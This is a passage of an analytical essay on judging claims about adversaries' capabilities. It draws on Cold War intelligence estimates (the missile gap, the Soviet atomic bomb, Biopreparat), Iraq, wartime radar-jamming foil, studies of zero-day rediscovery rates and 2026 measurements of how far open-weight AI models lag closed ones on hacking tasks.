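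The Soviet test record was better evidence, and it suggested slower progress. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to fire 20 to 30 more ICBMs by July 1959. By late August the Soviets had fired 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, had noticed the same mismatch in the summer of 1958. Convair's engineers thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, but the CIA had counted six Soviet tests. Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing most of the tests, not that the forecast was too high. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests, found none, and suspected that his informants had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

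The State Department has since published the main estimates of 1960 and 1961. In the first, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), the agencies agreed that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They wrote that the critical feature of the estimate was their judgment of Soviet goals, which rested partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need for various purposes. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had told Congress in January that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do, not just what they could do. The change was sensible, but the analysts had little evidence of Soviet intentions and mostly reasoned from what a rational attacker would want.

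Meanwhile, nobody could find the missiles. The Air Force was slow to share its list of suspected launch sites. After other agencies obtained the list, a joint working group evaluated about 95 possible sites and confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam. Inlow calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Even a patchy search should have found some trace of so large an effort. The Air Force answered that the search was missing critical evidence, and large areas had in fact not yet been photographed. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the flights over their territory ended.

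The next estimate appeared in August, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The agencies admitted that they could not identify any operational launch sites or any training of missile troops. They called the direct evidence insufficient and relied on general considerations instead. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, because the agencies had treated finding nothing as no evidence, when it should have led them to lower their figures.

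By then they disagreed so widely that they printed three rival forecasts. The table below combines the published estimates with the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and a secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
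| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
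| Actual launchers, by later CIA analysis | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates throughout, but they had no secret information about the true number. In February 1960 they too expected about 140 missiles by mid-1961.

New evidence changed the figures. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. Even with his report, the agencies still could not say in June whether they had found so little because their coverage was poor or because there was little to find. In an annex that month, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence than its bomber figures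 did.

Photographs from that June and July showed two launch complexes and no complexes at many suspected sites. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, the agencies lowered their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half the area where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

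When a search covers half the area, a single missile complex has an even chance of lying in the unseen half, but a large number of complexes are unlikely to all lie there. The analysts assumed that new complexes would have eight launchers each, so a force of 200 would need 25 complexes. If the Soviets had scattered these at random, the chance that all of them were in the unseen half would be negligible. The analysts were therefore right to rule out hundreds of missiles while allowing for a few they had not seen.

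Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the time, later wrote, as quoted in the Bulletin, that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four" ICBMs against about forty American ones, a ratio of ten to one. The September estimate contains no such figure, and its range would give the United States a lead of between 1.6 and 4 to one. The CIA later counted four Soviet launchers in mid-1961, so Ellsberg was right about the Soviet force but credited the analysts with more precision than they had.

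The Soviets had so few ICBMs because their first model was a poor weapon. It was huge, it needed elaborate support, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The September analysts inferred that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to field only a handful and wait for a better model. Parkinson and Potter write that continued testing of this missile had been the strongest evidence for a large deployment. But it was also the main rocket of the Soviet space programme, so the tests would probably have continued even without a large deployment.

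The photographs confirmed the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so not every estimate of the Soviet threat fell.

Some officers never accepted the negative evidence. According to Kaplan, Generals James Walsh and George Keegan of the Strategic Air Command, which operated America's nuclear bombers, gave briefings around 1960 meant to prove that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs showing no missiles could never count against this theory, because the missiles were supposedly hidden inside buildings.

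### The beam weapon of 1977

Keegan later became head of Air Force intelligence, and soon after retiring he was the main source of another alarm. On 2 May 1977 the trade magazine Aviation Week announced a Soviet breakthrough that might soon produce a beam weapon able to neutralise every American ballistic missile. Its editorial cited "hard proof" from eight successful tests. The Pentagon called the possibility remote (The New York Times, *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam*, 1977).

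The evidence looked impressive. Near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, satellites had photographed a building with concrete walls reportedly ten feet thick, rail tankers of liquid hydrogen, rings of sensors, and parts for enormous steel spheres that workers were burying in rock. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, Keegan's team had also predicted that the beam experiments would force the Soviets to vent hydrogen into the air. American instruments then detected hydrogen.

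Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, drew on a visit to the site that September to explain that it was a test station for nuclear rocket engines. The spheres held hydrogen propellant, the flames were exhaust, and the sensors monitored radiation from the tests.

The analysts' observations were real, but they misjudged how likely those observations would be without a beam weapon. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested nuclear rockets as an explanation. The United States had stopped developing them, and the Soviets had not announced any. When analysts haven't thought of an explanation, they give it no probability, which makes the one they favour look stronger than it is. A rocket engine was at least as likely to release hydrogen as a beam weapon, so correctly predicting the hydrogen was not evidence for a weapon over a rocket.

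Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had a different objection, that Keegan's case depended on a group of worst-case assumptions. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 17 percent.

Some sceptics also reasoned poorly. Aviation Week reported a general attitude among scientists that if the United States had failed to make a beam weapon work, the Soviets could not do it. They too were judging the adversary's abilities by their own country's, though their conclusion happened to be right. Pike adds that the Soviets used one reactor in the programme to test ideas for lasers, so the suspicion of beam research had some basis.

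### Who gains, and who can check

The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, because it would operate most of the American bombers and missiles built in reply, and its long-range forecasts were consistently the highest. Lanphier's company wanted missile contracts, and Stuart Symington, the senator who took up his complaint, wanted to be president. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money, so their low estimates served their interests too. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took those estimates seriously, partly because of this rivalry and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Even the CIA's analysts, who thought of themselves as independent, were eager for a larger role in military estimates. Since every estimate came from an interested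 party, rejecting estimates for that reason would have left none to use.

A speaker's interest affects how much weight a statement deserves. If people would raise the alarm whatever the facts, their alarm has a likelihood ratio near one, so it leaves the claim about as probable as before, not less probable. By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Between August 1960 and September 1961, the Air Force cut its own figure for mid-1961 from 200 to about 50. That cut was stronger evidence than a low figure from the Army.

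It would also be unsafe to trust the lowest figure as a rule. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* records that later in the 1960s, American forecasters underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States in missiles.

Secrecy made the missile gap harder to correct. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the new one. He also had the U-2 photographs, but he could not tell Congress they existed. Symington and his allies in the Senate heard only the Air Force figures. So did most strategists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, because the CIA stopped giving contractors the joint estimates after 1958. RAND's strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, but they did not know that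 some agencies expected 50. Their studies and the senators' speeches could look like separate confirmations of the gap, although both relied on the Air Force figures.

An outsider who cannot see secret evidence can still ask whether people with opposing interests have examined it and whether they agree. They can also check how the claim has changed over time. The 1957 estimate was 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1962 at the latest, but by February 1960 most agencies did not expect that many on launchers even by mid-1963. When a predicted date keeps getting later, forecasters should have to explain what they got wrong before anyone relies on the new date.

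## Allowing for programmes that nobody saw

In the late 1940s, the dates in American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb slipped, but the Soviets exploded one before the earliest date in any of them. Someone who remembers only the missile gap will distrust any forecast whose date keeps slipping, which would have been the wrong lesson then.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the forecasts made by the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates.

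| Forecast made | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 |

British intelligence did somewhat better, expecting a bomb by January 1951. The CIA office was paying so little attention that it repeated the mid-1953 date three weeks after the explosion and three days before President Truman announced the test, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. The National Security Archive records that the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the error was only a "few months". He can only have been counting from mid-1950, which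 his agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had called "remotely possible". Measured from mid-1953, the date the agency thought most probable, the error was nearly four years.

The analysts went wrong mainly by underestimating how much uranium the Soviets could get. Pre-war geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up the supplies elsewhere, so the analysts thought they knew the most the Soviets could do. But the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

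There was good evidence against the low figure. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. That was more in a week than the United States produced in a year, and the only use for such pure calcium on that scale was in making uranium metal. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures. The analysts calculated that the calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and that the Soviets seemed to be building two large reactors. But the estimated ore reserves, which were a guess about geology, were too small to supply such reactors. The analysts trusted that guess over the shipping figures and concluded that the programme was going badly.

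Sound intelligence could mislead them too. A declassified committee note at the National Security Archive reports "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. If the Soviets used only such reactors, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But they made their first plutonium in a reactor that used graphite instead.

In the bomber gap, the Air Force had mistaken what a factory could build for what it was building. Here, the analysts underestimated what the Soviets could build. They also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had German scientists, published American accounts and stolen secrets, and knew that a bomb would work. The office had called its first forecast "at best educated guesswork", but the forecast changed little for almost three years.

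### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, soon after its leaders had decided to expand their own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the expanded programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics, and Zilinskas lists 15 agents they developed, including smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. The civilian branch, Biopreparat, posed as part of the ordinary biotechnology industry and employed perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 people.

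In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, Wampler and Blanton (2001) trace how outsiders tried to explain the deaths. Soviet émigrés spoke of an explosion at a military site and a thousand dead. American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten infected meat.

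The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He was sceptical, with some reason, since most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Vets had also reported anthrax in animals before doctors reported it in people, which fitted the meat story. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

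He changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all the victims his team could place had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. The American analysts had been right about the leak but wrong to blame the later deaths on infected meat, since inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

Even a proven leak did not show that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, which allows defensive research. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive work. American specialists thought it must have been pounds. Insiders did more to settle the question. Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, in 1992. Alibek said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.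 In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and had violated the treaty, though Russia has since resumed denying it.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of cheating throughout the 1980s, so the programme was partly visible. But Wampler and Blanton judge that even those accusations understated it. After Sverdlovsk, the Soviets set up a replacement plant in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials learned its full extent only in the 1990s.

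Finding nothing is weaker evidence against a germ-weapons programme than against a missile force, because a germ-weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, while a missile force needs launch sites that a satellite can photograph. In the earlier missile example, the empty search alone would have cut a 30 percent chance that the force existed to about 4 percent, because the search would miss a real force only 10 percent of the time. Suppose a search for a biological programme would miss a real one 90 percent of the time and, like the missile search, would find nothing in 95 percent of cases where there was none. Finding nothing should then lower a 30 percent chance only to about 29 percent.

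### What the Soviets believed about the Americans

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and reporters watched as the United States destroyed its stocks. The scientists from the Soviet programme whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed nonetheless all had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Some found the briefings crude. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial.

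Less is known about what the leaders believed, because the documents remain secret. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known the truth but may not have passed it on, and that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for Soviet weapons. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who did most to promote the programme to the Politburo, apparently cared little for weapons. By Zilinskas's account, he wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetics and knew that the leadership would fund the work if he presented it as a military need. The claim about the adversary was false, and some of those who spread it probably knew that.

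The United States may have encouraged the mistake. The historian Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American counter-intelligence had used double agents to convey to Moscow the false story that a secret American programme continued. If so, the deception may have strengthened the case for the Soviet programme without causing the decision, but its importance is disputed. Zilinskas gives six reasons for the Soviet decision, and American deception is not among them. Soviet officials were already inclined to distrust Nixon's announcement, and Ovchinnikov had his own motives for raising the alarm.

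### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much larger than Western intelligence had realised. Part of it enriched uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Iraq tried to hide the equipment, and its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed the trucks taking it away. Iraq also denied until 1995 that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme.

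In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed its hidden chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s.

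The first mistake helped to cause the second. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in secret and could not produce full records, so analysts who remembered 1991 took the gaps in the records as a sign that it was still hiding weapons. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced the assessments.

The analysts were right to conclude from the events of 1991 that Iraq was good at hiding things. But even if a search would miss half of all real programmes, finding nothing roughly halves the odds that one exists, and the inspectors who returned in November 2002 could visit suspect sites in person. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. That should have weighed heavily against the nuclear claim, because enriching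 uranium takes large equipment. Finding nothing was weaker evidence against germ weapons, which Iraq could have made in a much smaller space.

### Radar-jamming foil

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany each discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would swamp enemy radar with false echoes. The British called the foil Window and the Germans called it Düppel. Each country held it back for fear that the other would copy it, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

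Cummings, in *People, ideas, machines VII*, summarises the memoir of R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff. The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942, but opponents, including the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt, had it stopped. That October a Danish agent reported overhearing two women from the German air force say that a British aircraft had confused a control station by dropping aluminium dust. Jones saw that the report was valuable even if the Germans had planted it, because they could not have invented the story without knowing the idea behind Window. In the previous section's terms, the report had a very high likelihood ratio whether or not the source was honest.

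Jones was right. A wartime German timetable reproduced in *Düppel considerations* shows that the air ministry called for immediate work on countermeasures that same month. The Germans had also run their own trials in 1942, and the results so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, that he had the reports destroyed.

Britain still waited until the night of 24 July 1943, when its bombers dropped the foil over Hamburg. It lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 percent of the force, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). At the 6 percent loss rate of earlier Hamburg raids, it would have lost nearly 50. Losses soon rose again as German crews learned to tell real aircraft from foil, and Britain lost 40 of about 600 bombers in a raid on Peenemünde that August.

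In this case, "they already have it" was true and people gave it too little weight. Once Britain had good evidence that the Germans knew of the foil, fear of teaching them was no longer a reason to wait. Britain still had other reasons to wait. The Germans were not using the foil, and British use might have prompted them to start while Britain's own radar was still vulnerable. Fighter Command also wanted proof that a newer radar could see through the foil. The Germans did drop foil over England in early 1944, but by then their bomber force was too weak to gain much from it.

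The German night-fighter commander, Josef Kammhuber, said after the war that the British had chosen exactly the right moment to use the foil. Weapons and Warfare reports that he thought German industry could have built large numbers of radar sets immune to it if Britain had used it earlier. This is one general's opinion, but it is a fair objection to the view that Britain wasted a year.

### What a list of cases can prove

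A sceptic can cite the missile gap, the beam weapon and Iraq in 2003. Someone raising the alarm can answer with the Soviet bomb, Biopreparat and Iraq in 1991. Neither list shows how often claims about adversaries are true, because people remember these cases for being misjudged.

Suppose that agencies make 200 forecasts, of which 160 are about right, 20 are too high (false alarms) and 20 are too low (missed programmes). Historians write about ten of the false alarms, five of the missed programmes and four of the forecasts that were right. More than half of the 19 cases that readers see are then false alarms, although only one forecast in ten was. False alarms also look twice as common as missed programmes, even though there were 20 of each.

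Correct estimates do get forgotten. The CIA office that missed the Soviet bomb also judged consistently, despite much alarming news, that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West. Steury writes that later research has vindicated that judgment. The agency still abolished the office in 1950, and critics cited its failure over the bomb more than any other reason. The record also leaves out missed programmes that nobody ever finds. If a programme stayed hidden, or a government closed it before anyone defected, the estimate that nothing was there counts as correct.

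Hindsight also makes people who turned out to be right look wise. In November 1939 British officials in Oslo received an anonymous report on German rockets, radar and the test site at Peenemünde. Jones recalled in a lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, that many people thought the Germans had planted it, reasoning that no one man could have known so much. The report proved largely correct, but the doubters' argument was reasonable, and people would now cite them as a model of caution if the report had been a plant.

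Haydn Belfield, a researcher, has used the missile gap and the feared Nazi bomb as warnings against needless races. A critic told him that he had featured two cases in which a rival was overestimated and barely mentioned cases in which one was underestimated. Belfield agreed that his cases could not show which error is more common, and said he would like someone to study that. He had meant them as cautionary tales, to make people check that they are really in a race before they start to sprint. That is a reasonable use of them, but the Soviet bomb is an equally good cautionary tale for people who feel safe. An assessor can therefore use these stories to decide what to check, but not to predict what the check will find.

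To measure the rate, researchers would have to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out. They might take every dated prediction about a foreign weapon in one agency's declassified estimates over 30 years and score each by the same rule. They would also have to list weapons that appeared without any forecast, and mark cases that nobody has been able to check as unknown. No such survey seems to exist for military technology in general. *Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, comes closest. It examined the American record on foreign nuclear programmes and found frequent errors in both directions. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials, so their error rate may not apply to biological or software programmes, which are easier to hide.

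## Estimating how soon an adversary will have it

"They soon will" is a claim about time, so an assessor should put a number on it. For a secret that someone else might stumble on, such as a flaw in a program, the assessor should estimate the rediscovery rate, which is the yearly chance that someone else independently finds what one party has found and kept secret. For a capability that several parties are working towards, such as a more powerful AI model, the assessor should estimate the lag, which is the time between one party reaching the capability and another matching it.

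If the annual rediscovery rate *r* stays constant, the chance that no one rediscovers a secret within *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, so the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 10 percent a year, the chance of rediscovery passes one half during the seventh year.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

Intelligence agencies and police forces collect zero-days, flaws that a program's makers do not know about, and use them to break into computers. As long as an agency keeps a flaw secret, nobody repairs it, and anyone else who finds it can use it too. In 2017, two teams tried to measure how often someone else finds the same flaw, and their results differed widely.

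For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of RAND used 14 years of private records from a group that finds flaws and writes attacks for them. They checked how many of the 207 flaws in the records other people had since found and made public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of this happening to a flaw was 5.7 percent within one year and less than 1 percent within the first 90 days. The average attack in the collection had a life expectancy of 6.9 years.

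Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the public records of four software projects instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had independently reported it. They found that 340 of the flaws, or 12.7 percent, had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones. It was 3.5 percent for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that sample had only 57 flaws.

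These are corrected figures. The version Herr and colleagues published in July 2017 gave a range of about 15 to 20 percent. They issued a revision in October after finding that many of the apparent duplicates for Chrome came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Chance of rediscovery within three years |
|---|---|---|
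| RAND | 5.7% | 16% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, Chrome | 10.8% | 29% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, all four projects | 12.7% | 33% |
| Herr and colleagues, July version | 15–20% | 39–49% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, Android | 21.9% | 52% |

The studies' results differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public finds flaws that a skilled private team already has, and the team had picked those flaws because they were useful for breaking in. Herr and colleagues asked how often any two people report the same flaw, including flaws that nobody could easily exploit. Less serious flaws seem to attract more finders. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9 percent, against 28.1 and 25.8 percent for the next two grades.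 An intelligence agency's flaws are probably more like Ablon and Bogart's sample, which is a reason to prefer their lower rate.

But both studies count only finders who report what they found. A foreign agency that found one of RAND's 207 flaws would have kept it secret. Ablon acknowledged this when presenting the study, and said that ideally researchers would compare several private collections. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if someone reported it before the fix became public, because few people report a flaw after that. The true rates are therefore likely to be higher than the measured ones, but we can't tell from either study how much higher.

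The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In the Android data, people had rediscovered 13.9 percent of flaws after one month. At that pace the figure would have reached 83 percent within a year, but it levelled off at 21.9 percent, partly because people find the easy flaws early and partly because reporting stops. RAND's figures suggest the opposite pattern, with a lower risk at first and a higher risk later. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 14 percent of flaws came to light each year, well above RAND's 5.7 percent. The three-year chances in the table are therefore rough guides, and RAND's 16 percent may be too low even for its own sample.

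Some people in the trade thought the flaws RAND studied were unusually long-lived. Brown, of the zero-day supplier Exodus, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). A supplier benefits when customers believe the zero-days they hold will expire quickly, but Brown had also seen many zero-days.

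### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

The US government has a standing procedure for this judgement, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When an agency learns of a software flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep it secret or tell the maker. If they tell the maker, the government can no longer exploit the flaw once users have installed the fix, but keeping it secret risks an adversary finding it too.

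Suppose that officials value three years' use of a flaw at 30 points and the damage from a hostile rediscovery at 100 points. They should keep the flaw only if the chance of hostile rediscovery within three years is below 30 percent. With RAND's rate they would keep it, and with the July rates of Herr and colleagues they would report it. With the revised rates, they would keep it if they used the 29 percent figure for Chrome and report it if they used the 33 percent figure for all four projects. Officials who agree on the value of the flaw and the damage it could do can therefore reach different decisions because they rely on different studies.

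The calculation also depends on who rediscovers the flaw. If only half of the rediscoverers would do harm and the rest would report it, the officials could accept a rediscovery chance of up to 60 percent, and keeping the flaw would be the better choice at every rate in the table. But an agency usually holds more than one flaw. If it holds 50, then at RAND's low rate it should expect outsiders to find about three each year, with a 95 percent chance that they find at least one.

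Commentators drew opposite lessons from the two studies. Lawfare's writer thought that if RAND's figures matched the agencies' own experience, prompt disclosure would bring relatively small benefits. Herr told CyberScoop that with a rate as high as the July paper's, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more carefully. The July paper also combined its rates with an outside estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of secret American flaws might account for up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues withdrew this calculation in the revision, explaining that no public research shows how a government's flaws differ from ordinary ones.

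### What AI has changed

Both studies predate AI models that can search code for flaws, and nobody seems to have repeated either measurement since. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from attempts to find the flaws that Anthropic had publicised for Mythos Preview. The Decoder describes two attempts, one by Aisle and one by Vidoc Security, which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both groups started from flaws that were already public, so their results are some evidence of the models' skill but don't show how often strangers would find the same flaw by chance.

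AI gives good reason to expect the rediscovery rate to rise. Herr and colleagues counted it as rediscovery when two parties found a flaw with the same tool, such as a fuzzer, which feeds junk data to software until it crashes. They pointed out that malicious parties are more likely to get a tool if it is widely available. An AI model that thousands of people run over the same code is such a tool, and its users will tend to find the same flaws. If AI made outsiders find flaws five times as fast, RAND's rate would rise from 5.7 to 25 percent a year, and the three-year chance from 16 to 59 percent. The factor of five is invented, but an official who still uses the 2017 rates is assuming that AI hasn't sped up outsiders at all, which is harder to defend.

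Many of the new finders will be defenders, who get the flaw repaired. This helps the public, but the agency that kept the flaw secret loses it. Keeping a flaw secret for years is therefore riskier than it was in 2017, whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Outsiders can test open-weight models, so researchers can measure their lag directly. The most detailed measurement for computer attacks is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually require at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic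 had released in February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran each model ten times on the simulated network attack that Mythos had completed, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as the weaker evidence because there are fewer network simulations than short tasks, and because a model that stalls in a simulation may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep working through a long task. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

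The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it stalls at the same step every time.

Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability and has a separate index for computer attacks. Barry used the second index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on another general index and looked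 up the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
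| Mozilla, length of tasks, September 2026 | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general index, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release of its weights | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 177 days |

The lag and its trend both depend on the skill. A general lag of two to four months is a poor guide to hacking, where the best open-weight models have been further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI's figure for hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four.

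All these figures show how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now, but estimating how soon an adversary will have today's best capability requires knowing how long the next catch-up will take. *How far behind are open models?* draws this distinction and also warns that the lag will look longer than it is if researchers test more closed models than open ones. The first model to pass a threshold on a test is often one that got lucky, and testing more closed models gives them more chances to be lucky. The measured lag can also grow simply because no better open-weight model comes out, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 64 to 93 days in a month.

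The same lag can also mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months leaves the follower behind by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A four-month lag means a factor of 1.4 at the older pace and 1.8 at the newer one. The lag can therefore shrink while the difference between what attackers and defenders can do widens.

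The lag of open-weight models may overstate how far behind China is. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company or agency may have better models that it has not released, and Raschka notes that laboratories in general may have reached these scores earlier in private. The open-weight lag shows when everybody gets a capability, including criminals with no laboratory, but a well-funded state could get it sooner.

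### When open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, hoping to give selected defenders a head start through Project Glasswing before that model or a similar one became widely available. Many people predicted that such a model would be widely available soon, and those predictions can now be scored.

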